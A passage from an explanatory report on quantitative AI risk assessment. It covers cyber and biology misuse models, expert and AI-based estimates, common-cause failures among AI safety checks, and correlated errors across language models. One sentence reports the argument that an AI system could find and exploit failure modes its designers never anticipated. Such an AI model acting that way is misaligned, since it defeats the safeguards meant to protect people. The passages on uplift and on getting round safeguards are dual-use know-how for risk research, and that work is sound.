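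Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year in dollars. The team broke down the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives. They included an objective only if failing at it would stop the attack.

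They began with a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The estimates below are for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups of this type | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom cost per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
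| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |

Nine steps in the attack can fail. The most likely estimate of the attackers' chance of success is between 50% and 90% at each step, but multiplying these estimates gives only a 6.4% chance that all nine succeed. Using the most likely value for every quantity gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year and damage of about $104 million.

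Some of these inputs are uncertain. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from others, then multiplied by rough shares for size, choice of victim and method, which left about ten. The estimated number of attempts also depends partly on the probability of success. One of the three figures behind the estimate of 200 came from dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. Using the 6.4% that the steps imply would have made that figure more than 50% higher.

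#### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues next had to work out how AI would change each factor. They used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. An expert would then answer questions such as "If an AI could solve every task up to this one, how likely would this attacker be to complete this step against this target?"

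The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert in each round. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the experts covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies.

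For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the one scenario that both the AI and human experts estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The eight AI-based results may well understate the risk.

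Human reviewers checked the baseline figures. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a test in which they secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

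#### Simulation and results

The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Thousands of runs would show how widely the total can vary. Because each run uses a single expert's ranges, the spread also reflects how much the experts disagree.

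The simulations compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the top scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateurs | Invoice fraud by email | Higher, with the largest rise |
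| One to three people | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three people | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against smaller companies | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| Leading state-level groups | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
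| Leading state-level groups | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Lower |

Expected damage was significantly higher again with the hypothetical AI, and so was the uncertainty. The increases in damage came mainly from more attackers or attempts in some scenarios, and from a higher success rate or more damage per attack in others. The biggest obstacle for attackers could also change. In the ransomware scenario with human estimates, attackers without AI found it harder to gain higher access rights than to move between computers, while attackers with the AI of 2025 found moving between computers harder. A company that based its defences on past attacks might therefore strengthen the wrong step.

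There is reason to doubt the two falls. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the AI estimator's assessment that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to its ranges. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, while the AI's were often narrower and more symmetrical. The paper calculates the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely number of attackers is 10, a range of 1 to 40 gives a mean of 13.5, while a range of 5 to 15 gives a mean of 10. Moving from the first range to the second would cut expected damage by about a quarter without any change in the best guess.

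#### What the models cannot show

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They have not checked the models against real incidents. The models assume that attackers can get round an AI's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their own methods. They also treat each step as either succeeding or failing, with no partial success. The experts estimated averages, so a rare attack with enormous damage may carry too little weight. The nine scenarios do not add up to the world's total cyber risk.

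In a comment on SaferAI's post, one reader doubted that so many small estimates were worth having. The reader suggested that experts might do better to look at a new AI model and estimate the yearly damage directly, because they would then allow for effects the risk models leave out. For example, if attacks became very profitable, many more people would attempt them, and victims would spend more on defence. SaferAI replied that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, and that a single total would not show which defences to improve. The reader answered that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers.

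Both sides have a point, but about different uses of the chain. A defender needs it to decide which step to strengthen, but a government that wants to know whether total damage will double has less reason to trust it, at least until somebody has compared its predictions with what happened. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to correct the detailed ones.

### Measuring one step in a laboratory

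Sometimes researchers can measure a step instead of asking experts about it. A chain from an AI model to a biological weapon must include a person doing laboratory work, and an AI that answers written questions well may not help much in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

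The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

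The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

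With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made completion of the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Someone who had estimated the probability of this step at 0.05 without AI would now estimate it at 0.066 with AI, with a range from about 0.035 to 0.12. A tenfold improvement from the models of mid-2025 therefore looks very unlikely, but the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

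The trial leaves this step uncertain for the models of late 2026. Its estimate applies to a particular set of models, used by people with four hours of training in using them. The models have since improved, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI systems for biology that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task on which the models in the trial often failed. They warn against treating their result as a worst case or applying it to models that people combine with other tools. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. It therefore provides no evidence about these further steps in the chain.

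The trial also gives reason for caution about expert judgement. In a related study, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high. SaferAI's models depend on the same kind of judgement. Where an experiment is possible, its results should therefore count for more than a panel's estimates, although it can only test existing AI models and may be out of date by the time it is published.

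### Capability thresholds as a shortened chain

In their safety frameworks, AI companies mostly name dangerous capabilities, test new models for them, and promise certain safeguards if a model has them, rather than calculate the whole chain. Murray and colleagues describe this as the usual approach in 2025, when Anthropic's framework was at version 2.2 and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each on their second version. OpenAI, for example, set one threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that would enable people with only basic training to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021.

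Such a threshold covers the first factor in the formula for misuse. Once tests show that the model has the capability, the company acts as if misuse and harm were likely and severe enough to justify the safeguards. This is practical because a company can test its own model but knows little about how many people want to misuse it. It also lets the company act before anyone has misused the model. For a harm as severe as a biological attack, waiting for good estimates of the later steps could be a serious mistake.

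The disadvantage is that the company cannot tell from the threshold whether its safeguards are sufficient. If tests showed that the hospital's model could piece together medical histories, the probability of harm would rise from 0.001 to 0.002. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten attempts at misuse would lower it to 0.0002, while one that stopped one in ten would lower it only to 0.0018. Both would satisfy a rule that only requires the company to have a safeguard.

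Deciding where to set a threshold is also hard. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, raises the question of whether companies should act once AI appears to increase cybercrime by 10%, or only at a higher figure. Answering it requires an estimate of the damage cybercrime already does, which a capability test cannot provide.

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would check their work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They add that safety-critical industries rule out some events altogether, whatever their estimated probability.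 Capability thresholds could serve a similar purpose for the most severe harms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A calculated chain could supply some of that evidence.

### What the method takes for granted

Calculating a chain requires a starting event. A wrong urgency rating and the launch of a cyberattack each happen at a particular time and place, so people can count how often they occur. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for AI's effects on the labour market, which build up gradually without a starting event.

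The assessor also has to be able to list the steps. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term to a model, a small probability that the harm happens in a way nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. Their scenarios also favour attacks that have happened before. They defend this choice for forecasts of about a year because they expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over that period.

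This analysis assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged. If AI doubled the success rate in the ransomware scenario, successful attacks would rise from 128 to 256 a year, provided the number of criminal groups stayed at ten. But higher profits would probably attract more groups, and a model that treats the success rate and the number of groups as independent would leave out the new groups' attacks.

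Finally, the method works best when one system or one attacker is responsible for the whole path. In SaferAI's scenario about stolen login details, the thieves' part ends when they sell the details, but much of the damage comes later, when the buyers use them in their own attacks. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft in detail but could only approximate the rest. They suggest connecting the model of the theft to a separate model of the buyers' attacks.

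## Why separate chains give wrong answers when risks interact

Joining a chain for the theft of login details to a second chain for the buyers' attacks gives the right total only if neither affects the other. If the attacks are profitable, though, buyers will pay more for login details and thieves will steal more of them. The general argument against separate chains has three premises and a conclusion:

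1. Separate chains give the right answer only if the steps in one do not influence the steps in another.
2. Shared causes, overloaded responders, feedback and adaptation make them influence one another.
3. The resulting error can be large.
4. Risks that interact therefore need a different kind of analysis.

The premises are well supported, with some qualifications. The conclusion needs more care, because engineers have been correcting for dependence for decades and could reasonably reply that their existing methods are enough.

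### When separate results can be combined

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. This rule holds whether or not the events influence each other. The sepsis chain followed this rule, because its figure for late blood tests came from patients whose condition a nurse had already missed. It is a mistake to multiply by a probability from a separate study in which the first event played no part, because the result is correct only if the first event does not change the probability of the second.

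Expected numbers are an exception, since they add up correctly even when the events depend on one another. Suppose each of the ten hospitals has a 0.05 chance of a serious rating error in a given week. The expected number of hospitals with an error is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, no matter how the errors are related. But the chance that all ten hospitals err in the same week does depend on how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If every error comes from a fault that affects all ten, it is 0.05, or 1 in 20.

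The middle column below shows the results if only a tenth of each hospital's errors come from a shared fault, which has a 0.005 probability each week of affecting all ten hospitals at once.

| In one week | Independent errors | One tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals with an error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one errs | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
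| Chance that at least four err | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all ten err | 0.0000000000001 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

A health ministry that wants to know how many hospitals will have errors this year can study each hospital separately and add the results. This doesn't work for the ambulance service, because it also needs to know how often errors happen at the same time. If it can work around wrong ratings at three hospitals but not four, independent errors would exceed that limit about once in 19 years, while fully shared errors would exceed it two or three times a year.

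Ignoring dependence can also make a risk look too high. The chance that at least one hospital errs falls from 40% to 5% when the errors are fully shared, because the hospitals then all err in the same few weeks. If a single error at any hospital were enough to cause the harm, analyzing the ten hospitals separately would overstate the risk.

### How chains come to influence one another

A shared cause is the simplest way for one chain to affect another. All ten hospitals use the same model, so a new version that misreads early sepsis can mislead all of them on the same day.

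Chains can also interact when they depend on the same people to stop them. In the event tree for one hospital, five wrong ratings a year led to 0.1 expected injuries. Suppose instead that all five happen on one crowded night, when the nurse and the laboratory each fail half the time. If a long wait still has a 0.4 probability of causing lasting harm, the expected number of injuries rises to 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, even though the model has made no more mistakes.

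Feedback occurs when a later step changes an earlier one. If wrong ratings send ambulances to a full department, the department gets more crowded and its nurses miss more wrong ratings. An event tree can't represent this loop because its branches never lead back to an earlier step.

Adaptation is harder to allow for because someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. Attackers use what they learn from their first 100 failures to write the next email, so an analyst who treats each email as a separate trial with the same chance of success can underestimate the risk. If each email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 18%. If the attackers improve their odds to 1 in 100 after the first 100 emails, it is 67%.

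Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can itself adapt in this way, by finding and exploiting ways to fail that its designers never anticipated. They compare assessing one to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A fault tree drawn before the system starts running would not include these failures.

Any of these influences may be weak. A half-empty department can absorb a few extra patients, and its nurses may check as carefully as before. The size of the error caused by assuming independence has to be measured.

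### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. Suppose a hospital installs two automatic checks on the triage model's ratings, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous errors. If the checks fail independently, both will miss the same error 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that both checks rely on the same language model, so they share some of its blind spots. A failure of several parts at once for one shared reason is a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) describes alongside more detailed methods. It splits each safeguard's failure probability Q into a part (1 − β)Q that affects only that safeguard and a part βQ that disables all of them together. For two safeguards, the probability that both fail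 is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If a tenth of failures share a cause, β is 0.1 and the probability that both checks fail is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108. That is nearly eleven times the figure for fully independent failures, even though 90% of each check's failures are independent of the other's.

A third check with the same weakness makes the contrast greater.

| Number of checks | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
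|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

The third check removes only about 8% of the risk, because the shared part stays at 0.001 however many checks the hospital buys. A calculation that treats the checks as independent would wrongly show the risk falling a hundredfold. The hospital would do better to spend the money on a check that works differently.

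AI developers face the same problem when they combine several safety methods for a model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven such methods against seven conditions in which they could fail, to see how much their weaknesses overlap. If all seven failed under the same conditions, using them together would protect people no better than using one.

A tenth is only an illustration, and the real share may be much lower. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 1.07% for motor-driven pumps in US nuclear plants, in groups of two. With that share, the probability that both safeguards fail would be about 0.0002, twice the independent figure. The share also depends on the cause. For the same pumps, it is about 1.5% among failures due to design, 1.9% among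 those due to human error and 3.5% among those due to the environment. The share therefore has to be measured to know whether assuming independence understates the probability that both safeguards fail by a factor of two or a factor of eleven.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Nobody has decades of failure reports for language models, but researchers have begun to measure how similar their mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did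 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different designs.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more agreement among models, which chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average when they got a question wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was too often in the minority.

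Both studies looked at which wrong answer the models gave. For two safeguards, it matters more how often both are wrong in the first place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this from the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The total can never exceed the lower of the two error rates. For example, two models with independent errors and error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong 0.5% of the time. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, they would both be wrong 5% of the time, even though each model's accuracy would be the same in both cases.

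Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true or false, and read the models' verdicts off their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A second way of reading that activity also gave a lower correlation for mixed pairs, but they both accepted a slightly higher share of false claims than same-family pairs did, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

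Using a different supplier could still reduce a hospital's risk. The models in the study made so many mistakes that about half of the overlap was due to chance. With error rates of 5%, the same reduction in correlation would cut the probability that both models are wrong by about a quarter, from 0.020 to 0.015. That would be worthwhile, but the risk would still be six times the 0.0025 for independent models.

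#### Larger groups of models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about the logical relation between sentences to nine models from seven families. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If nine judges have an average error correlation of 0.391, as these did, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

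9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous questions, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. But question difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Human annotators were also far from independent, but the same kind of calculation put them at 5.8 effective votes.

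Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest test of joint failure. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would count as a failure by every model. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed the same five. But on 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models got each question right. With only a few options to choose from, at least one model in a large group will usually happen to pick the right one. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions,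 every model failed the same ten.

This makes it hard to transfer the results to the hospitals. An urgency rating resembles a multiple-choice test because it is a choice among a few levels, but the hospitals all use the same model. Given identical patients, their ratings would almost always be wrong together. Their errors differ because each hospital sees different people. Patients become more alike during an influenza epidemic, so the shared part of the errors is probably largest in the weeks when the departments are already full.

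Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgement affects job applicants. In their simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm picked its model at random, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error, but assuming independence still underestimates the share without interviews by a factor of more than sixty.

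### Existing tools for dependence

A risk engineer could accept all of this and still deny that interacting risks need a new kind of analysis. Multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent is bad probabilistic risk assessment, and textbooks have warned against it for decades. On this view, an analyst who gets the ten-hospital example wrong only needs to use the existing tools properly.

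This is a strong objection. Touzet and colleagues make a related point when they criticise published attempts to quantify AI risk for tending to overlook dependence. They recommend methods that can represent it, including copulas and Bayesian networks. Nuclear engineers also have common-cause models, some more detailed than the beta-factor model.

#### Common-cause models

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every part at once. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, also allows for causes that disable only some parts. Analysts use the records of a group of similar parts to calculate the share of failure events in which exactly one part failed, exactly two failed, and so on.

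Suppose a group of three safeguards has 100 recorded failure events. In 95 of them one safeguard failed, in three of them two failed, and in two of them all three failed. The shares are α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. If Q is again 0.01, the probability that all three fail is

(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q ≈ 0.0000009 + 0.0000043 + 0.0002 = 0.000205.

The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers a shared failure of two and a separate failure of the third, and the last covers a shared failure of all three. The total is about 200 times the independent figure of 0.000001. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, and so from two events out of a hundred.

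This dependence on rare events makes the method hard to use even in the nuclear industry. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events in US plants fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with less data, even though they already pool 15 years of records. A hospital whose AI model changes every few months has no comparable record to pool.

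The NRC's models also normally include common causes of failure only among parts that do the same job in the same system. They leave out causes that affect different systems because the groups of parts would become too large and the data too thin. For similar equipment in different reactors at one site, the NRC has so far used a rough correction. A preliminary review of 341 events found that only about 10% involved more than one reactor, so analysts multiply the usual common-cause shares by 0.1 until better estimates are ready.

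Different types of equipment can share a weakness too. In 1998, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, which had two types partly so that they would not fail together. The NRC advises against modelling such shared subcomponents explicitly, because the data are too limited, and tells analysts to treat them as a source of uncertainty. Similarly, two AI products from different companies may contain the same underlying model, and the hospitals that buy them may not know it.

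Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence in digital control systems. Several copies of a program that do the same job may fail together, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. But if many parts of a plant depend on one digital system, analysts should model that system directly instead of using past failures to estimate what fraction are shared. The ten hospitals fit the second case because one company supplies their triage model, so the analysis should treat that model as a single part on which they all depend.

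#### Copulas

A copula is a function that combines the probabilities of separate events into a joint probability. The analyst first estimates how likely each event is by itself, then chooses a copula to describe how the events depend on each other. If two hospitals each have a 0.05 chance of error, the copula for independence gives a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 chance that both make an error, and the copula for complete dependence gives 0.05. Other copulas can give values in between.

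One of these is the Clayton copula, which makes extreme outcomes tend to occur together. In its simplest version, the chance that n hospitals all err is

1 / (n/0.05 − n + 1).

For two hospitals this is 1/39, or 0.026, and for ten it is 1/191, or 0.005.

Another copula can fit the same pairs of hospitals equally well. Suppose a shared fault affects all ten with a probability of 1 in 40, and each hospital's other errors are independent. Each hospital still has a 0.05 chance of error, and any two still err together with a probability of exactly 1/39. But all ten now err together in 1 week out of 40, nearly five times as often as the Clayton copula predicts. An analyst with perfect data on every hospital and every pair could not tell which answer was right.

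Chen proves that, for any group of three or more, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, the kind that banks have used for bundles of loans, to all the pairs among the 67 models. It predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of the maths problems, and a Clayton copula predicted 2.6%. The observed rate was 5.2%, which suggests that every model fails on some problems for a common reason that comparisons between pairs do not capture. Chen therefore recommends measuring joint failure directly, which the ten hospitals could do only by pooling their records.

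#### A Bayesian network for the ten hospitals

A Bayesian network represents why events coincide, while a copula describes only how often they do. The network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it, and a probability table for every variable. A small network for the region might have an arrow from a fault in the triage model to each of the ten hospitals, and arrows from the hospitals to the ambulance service.

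| Variable | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a fault this week | None | 0.05 |
| A given hospital's ratings are seriously wrong | Fault | 0.81 |
| | No fault | 0.01 |
| Ambulances go to full departments | At least four hospitals wrong | 0.6 |
| | Fewer than four wrong | 0.001 |

The chance of an error at any one hospital is 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.05, as before, so a hospital looking only at its own records would see nothing unusual. But in about 5% of weeks, at least four hospitals are now wrong at once, almost always because the model has a fault. The chance that ambulances go to full departments is therefore 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.031 a week. An analyst who assumed independent errors and kept the rest of the table would get 0.0016, about a nineteenth of that.

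The network also helps after a failure. Suppose one hospital discovers that its ratings were seriously wrong this week. The probability that the model has a fault rises from 0.05 to (0.05 × 0.81)/0.05 = 0.81. The probability that a second hospital's ratings are wrong rises from 0.05 to 0.81 × 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.01, or about 0.66. This is a reason to telephone the other nine hospitals immediately, which separate chains would miss because they would leave the second hospital's probability at 0.05.

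### Where these tools stop working

The network was easy to build partly because the ambulance service's table has only two rows, one for at least four wrong hospitals and one for fewer. This assumes it doesn't matter which hospitals are wrong, but four neighbouring ones could leave a whole city without reliable ratings, while four scattered ones might cause little trouble. To allow for every case, the table would need a separate probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of right and wrong hospitals. Analysts can avoid this by assuming a simple rule for how the causes combine, but the wrong rule may remove the interaction they wanted to study.

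Loops are another difficulty, because the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot lead back to where they started. If crowded departments make nurses miss more errors, and missed errors make departments more crowded, the analyst has to copy each variable for every week and draw arrows from one week to the next. The small network has twelve variables, so a year would take 624. A computer can manage this if the same tables apply every week. The method works much less well when attackers learn, staff change their habits or the developer releases a new model, because the tables then change too.

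The network omits any variable that nobody thought of. Suppose the ten hospitals bought their triage systems under different brand names, and the analyst did not realise that all ten contained the same model. The network would have no variable for a shared fault, and would again put the probability of all ten hospitals erring together at 1 in 10 trillion. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of arrows is a strong assumption and difficult to validate fully. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a generous safety margin for risks that nobody can foresee.

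Good records can sometimes expose such a mistake. If the fault occurred in 1 week out of 20, a year of pooled records would probably include two or three weeks in which most of the hospitals were wrong, and an analyst who saw them would start looking for a shared cause. If it occurred once in 20 years, the records would probably contain no sign of it until the disaster. An analyst can also overlook a step in a single chain, but if that step is inside one hospital, its staff may notice it. No single organisation sees the link between the hospitals and the ambulance service.

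The engineer's objection therefore holds for shared causes that analysts have identified and can estimate, such as a fault in a model that all the hospitals are known to use. It also holds for overloaded responders, if analysts know roughly how much work makes them start to fail. It holds for feedback only while the rules stay the same from one period to the next, and even then a simulation may be more practical. It fails when attackers or AI systems change the rules in response to the safeguards, or when nobody has noticed that two systems are connected.

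Where the objection holds, it is too strong to say that these risks need "a different kind of analysis". Ordinary probabilistic risk assessment provides the mathematics, but someone has to apply it to the ten hospitals and the ambulance service together, with data from all of them. Where the objection fails, more careful arithmetic will not help until someone finds the missing connection or works out how the other side might respond.

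## Searching for combinations and routes of spread

An orderly search makes it easier to find connections that nobody has noticed. Wisakanto and colleagues built one into PRA for AI, their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, which comes as a spreadsheet with a user guide. To analyze direct hazards, assessors work through a list of an AI system's properties, write scenarios for the harms that each could cause, and estimate each harm's severity and likelihood. To analyze interactions, they can then examine pairs of properties and consider how a harm might spread.

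### One aspect at a time

The framework calls these properties "aspects" and sorts them into four categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as make plans or use other software.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects where knowledge can be dangerous, such as computer security.
- Affordances are the access and surroundings that allow it to act, such as permission to change a record.
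- Impact domains are where the harm ends up, whether among individuals, in society or in the natural world.

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists 61 aspects in ten groups. A path to harm runs from a capability, a piece of knowledge or an affordance to an impact domain, so assessors can trace it forward with event trees or backward with fault trees.

To examine one aspect, they use what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis. They assume the aspect reaches the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others fixed, and consider which new harms become possible. At one of the ten hospitals, for example, they might keep the triage model's skill constant but let it write to patient records as well as read them. A faulty output could then delete an allergy warning, which was impossible before. They want to find the level at which a new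 kind of harm appears, so that testers know where to look.

The spreadsheet includes nine-level scales to help with this. On the scale for how well a system models the world, a system at level 3 can accurately predict the direct consequences of its own outputs, and one at level 6 can model what other intelligent agents might do. The top of the scale is less useful because level 8 extends to "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence", which no tester could check.

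Bottleneck analysis has the usual weakness of holding everything else fixed. In the pharmacy example, an assessor would find only the risk added under the pharmacy program's current permissions.

For each aspect, assessors also look for harm from incompetence and harm from competence. The triage model causes the first kind when it mistakes sepsis for influenza, and the second when it pieces together a patient's medical history for a prying employee. Accuracy tests can measure many kinds of incompetence. Harmful competence is harder to test for because there is no list of right answers. Wisakanto and colleagues expect it to cause the larger harms. The two can combine. If the triage model explains its ratings persuasively but is wrong about sepsis, nurses may overrule it less often than they would a less persuasive model.

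### Pairs of aspects

After studying the aspects separately, assessors can fill in an "aspect interaction matrix", a grid with a cell for each pair of aspects. They consider whether the two aspects together create a path to harm that neither creates alone, amplify an existing risk, or turn it into a different kind of risk. When they find a meaningful interaction, they write a new scenario, explain how it works and estimate its severity and likelihood.

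A small matrix for the hospitals might use one aspect from each category.

| | Medical knowledge | Permission to change prescriptions | Ambulance service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to instruct other programs | Amplifies: staff question a wrong instruction less if it sounds expert | Enables: a wrong rating can lead to a wrong prescription without human action | Enables: the model could redirect ambulances itself |
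| Medical knowledge | | Amplifies: a wrong dose looks plausible to the pharmacist | Transforms: a mistake about one illness becomes a mistake about which departments have room |
| Permission to change prescriptions | | | No interaction found |

The pharmacy interaction now has its own cell, so assessors are less likely to overlook it. But they still have to estimate its size, and an entry of "no interaction found" means only that they did not think of one.

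#### Why nobody can check every combination

A set of n aspects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, and, in total, 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more.

| Aspects | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 61 | 1,830 | 35,990 | About 2.3 billion billion |

If each combination took ten minutes, a team could check the 45 pairs in about a day. The 1,830 pairs would take 305 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. Checking every combination of 20 aspects would take almost twenty years of nonstop work.

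Wisakanto and colleagues therefore limit the systematic search to pairs. For larger combinations, they suggest drawing on catalogues of known threats and on threats that assessors can imagine. Their recommended standard assessment also saves time by working mainly with the ten groups of aspects, but assessors can then easily miss an interaction within a group, such as one between access control and the tools available to a system, which both belong to the affordances group.

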